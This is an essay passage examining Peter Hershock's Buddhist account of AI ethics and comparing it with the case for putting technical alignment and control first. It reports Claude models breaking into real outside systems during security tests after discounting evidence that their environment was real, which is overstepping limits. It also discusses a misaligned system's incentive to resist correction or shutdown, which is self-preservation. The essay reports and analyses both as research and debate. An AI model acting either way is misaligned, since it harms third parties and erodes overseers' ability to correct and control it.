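Hershock's boldest proposal is the data strike, or "connectivity strike". He suggests that the world's 200 million or so college students stay off social media for a week. They would demand that the companies spend 10% of their profits on research and development for the Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations targets on poverty, health and schooling that ran until 2015. He compares it to a hunger strike, which differs from a fast because it comes with demands.

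The conflict of values begins within each student, who wants free apps that her friends use but also wants poor children to have food and schools. Her hours online earn money for the companies, and she has no say in how they spend it. She is also in conflict with the companies, which want those profits for their shareholders or their next product. A week offline, like a fast, might make these conflicts clearer by showing her which parts of her online life she misses.

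The proposal requires commitments from both the students, who have to stay off the apps together, and the companies, which have to give up a tenth of their profits. The students' leverage looks weak. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported revenue of about $164 billion and profit of about $62 billion for 2024, with roughly 3.3 billion people using its apps each day. If each student brings in as much revenue as the average user, losing the students for a week would cost Meta about $190 million, while meeting their demand would cost about $6 billion a year. A company that considered only money would wait out the strike, and Hershock concedes that people can't strike every week.

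Hershock told AI & Faith that AI systems cannot improve without people's data, but a week-long data strike would have little effect on a system trained on years of it. The strike would matter mainly because it would cause embarrassment and prove that 200 million people could leave at once.

Progress would be easy to measure if it meant money. Hershock recalled, though he said he was unsure of the figure, that meeting the goals would cost around half a billion dollars. That is far too low, since the World Bank estimated in 2002 that meeting them would take an extra $40 billion to $60 billion in aid a year. Still, $6 billion from one company would be a serious contribution.

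But by Hershock's definition the payment alone would not resolve the predicament, because resolution means changing the ends people pursue. The companies could pay and go on capturing attention as before. Worse, the fund would grow with their profits, so a student who cared about hunger would have a new reason to keep scrolling. Demanding feeds that end, or data collectives that the companies had to negotiate with, would be closer to Hershock's own design aims. Progress would then mean that six months later students used the apps differently and preferred it, and that the companies earned less from compulsive use. A bargain that paid for vaccines would still be worth having, whether or not it counted as a resolution.

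### Can improvisation fail?

If there are no fixed rules and no final goal, it is hard to see how anyone could improvise badly. The rising standard adds to the difficulty, because when even good conduct isn't good enough, the advice is to keep going whether one succeeds or fails. This objection and the next two come from Hershock's own wording, not from a published critic.

Hershock's best reply is a story he told on the podcast. When asked how to recognise someone who is faring well on the Buddhist path, the Buddha said that compassion, loving-kindness, equanimity and joy in others' good fortune would fill the whole situation around that person. He did not mention a special glow or an air of tranquillity, so the test is what happens to other people. Hershock adds that one should differ for others in ways that *they* value, which means they help judge the result. At the hospital, the panel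 would have to ask patients and relatives how the rule was working, and if the patients felt betrayed, the rule would have failed.

This is a real test, similar to the one a band uses when it improvises. No rule specifies the right note, but the other players can hear a wrong one. They share a musical taste, though, and the parties to a predicament may not share a standard for judging the result. If the patients are content and the relatives are furious, Hershock doesn't say whose verdict counts. He also doesn't say when to ask them, so people whose improvisation is going badly can always say that it isn't finished. The hospital could fix that by agreeing on a review date and on what would make it drop the rule. Nothing in Hershock's account forbids this, as long as the panel can also revise those terms.

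### Time and responsibility

In the 2022 conversation with Richard, Hershock said humanity had perhaps ten to twenty years before it lost the chance to correct its course, and four of those years have passed. Yet in the 2020 article he wrote that ethical improvisation is "neither common nor coercible". On the podcast he mentioned an estimate that surfers need seven years to become competent, and ethics is presumably harder. The same difficulty appears in the title of the East-West Center's report on a panel that included him, *Scholars urge a "revolution in human nature" while we still have a chance* (2021).

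Hershock could answer that not everyone has to change first. He says that the Zen master Dōgen put his monastery on a mountain so that a small community, practising intensely, could transform all of Japanese society. But Dōgen had no deadline, so a better answer is that taxes, data collectives and strikes don't need virtuosos. A legislature can pass a data tax by an ordinary majority, and the tax will apply to people who have never meditated. That answer works, but it makes institutions urgent and personal cultivation a longer project, which is nearly the reverse of Hershock's emphasis.

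For the most part, Hershock does not excuse companies and governments, despite his emphasis on inner change. He told AI & Faith that they deserve much of the blame and that personal solutions alone cannot fix the attention economy. His proposed tax would fall on companies first. Other Buddhists have addressed institutions directly. Nan Tien Institute's *Buddhist Data Principles* (2026), a submission to a United Nations working group, recommends ethical guardrails for data governance and algorithms that optimise for collective well-being.

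The charge still has some force, for two reasons. Hershock is vague about enforcement. He asked who would collect the data tax and answered, "who knows?" He also holds that nothing can happen without people's willing engagement. That may be true of someone scrolling through videos, but a claimant whose benefits depend on an algorithm did not choose it and can't go on strike against it. She needs a right of appeal and an official with the power and time to overrule the system.

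## The case for technical alignment first, and where it parts from Hershock's

An official's power to overrule an AI system protects a claimant only if the system complies. Developers cannot yet guarantee that highly capable systems will, and many alignment researchers think developers must be able to before anyone can usefully ask whose values AI should serve. Their argument conflicts with some of what Hershock has said, though they are not responding to him.

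### Why some researchers put control first

A common starting point is a definition by Paul Christiano, who pioneered the alignment of language models at OpenAI. An AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do" (quoted in jasmi.news). Researchers call this intent alignment. The definition applies equally whether H is a nurse or a swindler, so engineers can work on intent alignment without first agreeing about ethics.

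The question is hard because developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its aims into it line by line. They reward some outputs and discourage others, and the system keeps whatever internal habits earned the rewards. Those habits may match the developers' intentions only in the situations they tested. Even if every government agreed on the same values, developers would still need a way to make a powerful system act on them when nobody was watching and the circumstances were new. A system with other aims would also have a reason to resist correction, since it can't achieve much once people have switched it off. People can fix a poor choice of values later if they can still correct the system, but even a perfect choice may do them no good if they can't.

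Researchers disagree about how likely alignment is to fail. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Lawfare calls their thesis unproven, because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve. His view is compatible with putting control first, and only makes that work look more feasible.

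The argument assumes that engineers can separate how to align a system from choosing its values. *The problem with the word alignment* calls this assumption "content indifference" and criticises the field for taking it for granted. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) give a technical reason to doubt it. They argue that models are easily misaligned because developers add values only after the core capabilities are in place. They propose "model raising", which would build values into the training data from the start, partly by rewriting the data in the first person as lived experience. If they are right, somebody has to choose the values before training begins.

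"Alignment" also covers several aims. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* argues that a measure can promote alignment in one sense and damage it in another. For instance, training a model to accept any correction from its operator guards against a runaway system but makes the model more useful to a criminal operator. These objections don't defeat the narrower claim that people need some reliable way to correct a system that departs from their values, whatever values they choose.

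### Two readings of Hershock

In its weaker form, Hershock's claim is only that technical alignment is not enough. He takes this position in his January 2025 essay, and the Buddhism & AI Initiative similarly wants people to address predicaments "in addition to solving AI safety problems". Few researchers who put control first need to disagree with this. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Clearer Thinking that concentration of power is a separate concern from existential risk. Against this weaker claim, the case for putting technical alignment first is mostly an argument about how to divide time and money.

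The strong reading of Hershock's view comes from his February 2020 Harvard talk, where he called the worldwide effort to design human-centred AI aligned with human values "misplaced cogency" and "a really good response to the wrong concern". He thought people should worry less about a superintelligence pursuing its own interests than about systems already serving current human values. The argument for control is a direct objection to this claim, because people could resolve every conflict among themselves and still be in danger from a system that does not do what anyone intends.

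Hershock was less consistent at Harvard than the phrase suggests. Shortly before it, he called worry about superintelligence prudent and said "we should put some steps in position now". Shortly after it, he said "we shouldn't really be concerned" about superintelligence. He also called the concern prudent in an article that year, so the first statement is probably closer to his considered view.

The strong reading has a better defence than the one he gave. A general would hesitate to deploy an AI weapon that ignored half its orders. Reliable obedience would remove that reason to hesitate, so engineers could succeed completely and still make a war or a dictatorship worse. Control still matters, since the general's enemies would hardly be safer with weapons that nobody could stop. But because reliable control can also do harm, the question of who gives the orders can't be left until much later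 than the engineering.

### What depends on the timing

At Harvard, Hershock said that superintelligence might be 50, 200 or 1,000 years away, and that nobody knew. In the 2020 article, he called the existential threat from artificial general intelligence "a long distant worry". He expected the ethical singularity, the point at which people lose the chance to correct their own course, in ten to twenty years. On those estimates, it would arrive by 2040, at least thirty years before superintelligence.

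That gap is now very hard to defend. AI Frontiers noted in September 2025 that AI systems had gone in two years from struggling with basic reasoning to drafting legal briefs, solving advanced mathematics problems and diagnosing medical conditions at expert level. They are not yet superhuman at everything. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that one leading model, asked to invent a training method, achieved only 15% of the gain of a recent human method it had not seen. Still, anyone who wants to postpone worrying about superintelligence until the second half of the century needs a much better reason than Hershock offered in 2020.

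Hershock's argument that AI amplifies conflicts among human values does not depend on a long gap between the two dangers, and more capable systems would amplify those conflicts faster. But he ranked the dangers on the claim that one would come "long before" the other. If both could arrive in the 2030s, the order of arrival gives no reason to attend to one first. He also said that superintelligence, if it came, would come "extraordinarily quickly", which is a reason to prepare early.

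Hershock's position has since changed. In 2022, Richard and Hershock placed superintelligence on "the far scientific horizon", and Hershock denied that growing misalignment would be the greatest threat from AI. But he called the existential risks posed by artificial superintelligence "undeniable" in the abstract of a talk listed for 23 October 2025 in American University's *The 26th McDowell Conference* (2025). The abstract also refers to the work needed to align AI with "human intentional freedom". So he now accepts alignment as a goal, but wants AI aligned with people's ability to form and change their intentions rather than with the intentions they happen to have.

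Hershock has not changed his view of what should come first, however. Less than two weeks after the conference, Religion News Service quoted him as saying that people had "some work to do first" before aligning AI with themselves. That would be sound advice if AI developers were willing to wait. Hershock seems to want them to wait. AI & Faith reports that what he saw of digital technology in China convinced him that people needed to "put the brakes on".

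The two sides can also most easily cooperate on slowing down. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes a public statement from October 2025 that sets two conditions for developing superintelligence: broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Engineers would have to meet the first condition, and the second would give the public a say in whether it wanted the result. The Future of Life Institute, which was behind the statement, also supported the Buddhism & AI Initiative at its launch. According to Chris Scammell's *The Buddhism and AI Initiative*, its leaders include Hershock and Scammell himself, who had recently been chief operating officer of the AI-safety startup Conjecture.

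### Misbehaviour without a conflict of values

If every serious harm from AI came from conflicts between human values, resolving those conflicts would make AI safe. Two events from 2026, neither taken from Hershock, help to test this.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models their environment was simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

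This looks like a technical problem by Hershock's definition. The company, its testers and the owners of the outside systems all wanted the models to stay inside the test. They could also have said in advance that a solution would keep the test environment closed and make a model stop if it found evidence of a real target.

Hershock could reply that competition also contributed to the incidents. Companies racing to build models that finish difficult tasks may check their test environments less carefully and reward persistence more than caution. This is plausible, and it would make the wider setting a predicament even if the faults were technical. But a laboratory with no rivals would still need a method for teaching a model when to stop, although it would have more time to find one.

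The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is nearly the reverse. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld that designation by two to one, although a California court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

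Better alignment would not settle this dispute and could make it worse. The more precisely Anthropic can shape what Claude will do, the more reason the government has to worry about the company's influence. Even if Claude were perfectly obedient, someone would still have to decide whether it should obey Anthropic or the government. Courts can decide which side prevails, and the military can buy from another supplier, but the two sides would still want different things.

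### Can engineers help with the conflicts themselves?

Some researchers try to design AI that accommodates disagreement between people. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes three ways to do this. Asked about assisted dying, a model could set out the range of reasonable answers. It could answer from a perspective the user chose, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one. Or it could give different answers to different users, in proportion to how common each view is in a population. These designs work better when the model is only giving advice than when one decision binds everybody, as when a hospital has to write a single policy.

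For binding decisions, researchers use social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one result. Developers already combine preferences, often without choosing a rule. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that standard training on human comparisons implicitly uses the Borda count, which gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another.

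Suppose 100 people rank three chatbot answers from best to worst. Fifty-five rank them A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Voters ranking it above each rival | Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55 over B, 55 over C | 110 |
| B | 45 over A, 100 over C | 145 |
| C | 45 over A, 0 over B | 45 |

B wins the Borda count, though a majority prefers A to B. If the developers drop C, which came last, A wins by 55 to 45. Neither result is a mistake, because the Borda count gives weight to the 45 people who put A at the bottom and majority rule doesn't. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Somebody has to decide which condition to give up, much as a lender has to decide which standard of fairness to break.

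Voting rules can only aggregate people's existing preferences, but deliberation can change them. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group write down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might endorse, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses those predictions to hold a simulated election and shows the group the winning statement. The members criticise this statement, and the system revises it.

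Across the experiments, which involved 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The process did more than aggregate opinions, because some people changed their minds after seeing other views. It also provided some of the clarity that Hershock asks for. He also asks for commitment, but participants needed little of it, since they could endorse a statement about taxes without paying more tax.

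A larger exercise in Bowling Green, Kentucky, had a similar limit. In 2025, nearly 8,000 residents voted on about 4,000 ideas for the area's future, and Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to summarise the results. More than half of the ideas won at least 80% agreement. But residents voted on each idea separately, so they never had to say what they would give up to get it. Hershock's earlier example of hunger suggests that the difficulty usually starts when people have to make that choice.

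*Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Sara Fish and colleagues, uses a language model to write a short list of statements, rather than a single one, that proportionally represents a population. With 100 people and five statements, there should be no group of 20 who would all rate some missing statement above a given level while each rates their assigned statement below it. This keeps a minority's view visible instead of blending it into a compromise. The list helps people see where a conflict lies, but they still have to deal with it themselves.

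Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz come closer to Hershock from the engineering side. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they argue that mathematics alone cannot make terms such as "safe" precise, because their vagueness partly reflects disputes over what a system is for. They want developers to identify the choices these disputes raise at each stage of development and give affected people ways to object. They agree with Hershock that a better formula would not be enough, but unlike him they rely on procedures for dissent and do not expect the parties themselves to change.

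Contemplative AI, a 2025 proposal, would build four Buddhist ideas into AI models: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care. Emptiness, for example, is supposed to stop a system from fixing rigidly on one goal. When researchers prompted models to reflect on these ideas, scores on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, improved by 0.96 standard deviations (a unit based on how much results normally vary). In the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, cooperation and joint reward rose by more than seven standard deviations.

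The gap of seven standard deviations probably reflects how little the models' play varied more than how compassionate they were. The benchmark result is more useful and suggests that Buddhist ideas can help with a technical problem. But changing how a model plays a game does not change what its users want. Hershock also has reason to distrust the project if it goes too well. He told AI & Faith that he worried about a future in which engineers produce spiritual experience and people no longer have to make an effort. He compared it to the Buddhist realm of the gods, whose inhabitants live so pleasantly that they lack the struggles needed for awakening. Similarly, if a model settled every quarrel kindly, its users might not get any better at settling quarrels themselves.

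### Whose conflict is it?

Hershock defines a predicament as a conflict among "our own" values, aims and interests. That definition fits someone who wants both to watch another video and to go to sleep, but it fits a warehouse less well. Suppose an AI system sets the pace of work so fast that a packer has no time to go to the toilet. Her employer wants more parcels an hour. Their ends conflict, but she needs a union or a labour inspector and has no obvious need to revise her own ends.

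Others have made this objection about AI alignment in general. Much like Hershock, *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares alignment to a marriage, which people have to keep negotiating and never solve. It also points out that the "we" in "AI that does what we want" is more than one party. *Who is AGI for and who benefits from AGI* warns that early choices could lock in the values of an "unexamined, unrepresentative" group of creators. Both points count against Christiano's definition, since it requires someone to be H. In the warehouse, a system perfectly aligned with its operator would serve the employer.

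Hershock does consider power. At Harvard he cited figures on extreme wealth and said such inequality should worry people. But in the 2020 article he writes that the worry is "not just an exploitation of the many by the few", and moves on to the desires that AI reinforces in everyone. That emphasis is defensible for social media, where rich and poor users can fall into the same habits. For the packer it gets the order wrong, because even years of meditation would not by themselves change her shift.

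Value pluralists raise a different difficulty. Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that genuine goods, such as liberty and equality, can conflict, and that there is no common measure to rank them. Even people who fully understand the conflict have to give up some of one good to get more of the other. Berlin thought the belief that all good things must fit together was both false and dangerous, because people who held it had been willing to sacrifice others for the final harmony.

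Hershock's ethical ecosystem, in which many traditions contribute and none takes over, is fairly close to Berlin's outlook, but his account of resolution is not. He told Richard that people "must have sets of values that are not fraught by conflict". Berlin would answer that a person with no such conflicts has probably stopped caring about something worthwhile. Elsewhere Hershock asks only for values that conflict less. That is easier to defend, but someone should still check what people gave up to reduce the conflict.

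If Berlin is right, people will never finish deciding what AI should do, and the best they can expect is a series of tolerable compromises. That counts against treating the choice of values as a task to complete after the engineering. It is also a good argument for the engineering, because a hospital that regrets this year's compromise can adopt a better one next year only if its software will follow the new rule. This argument doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence.
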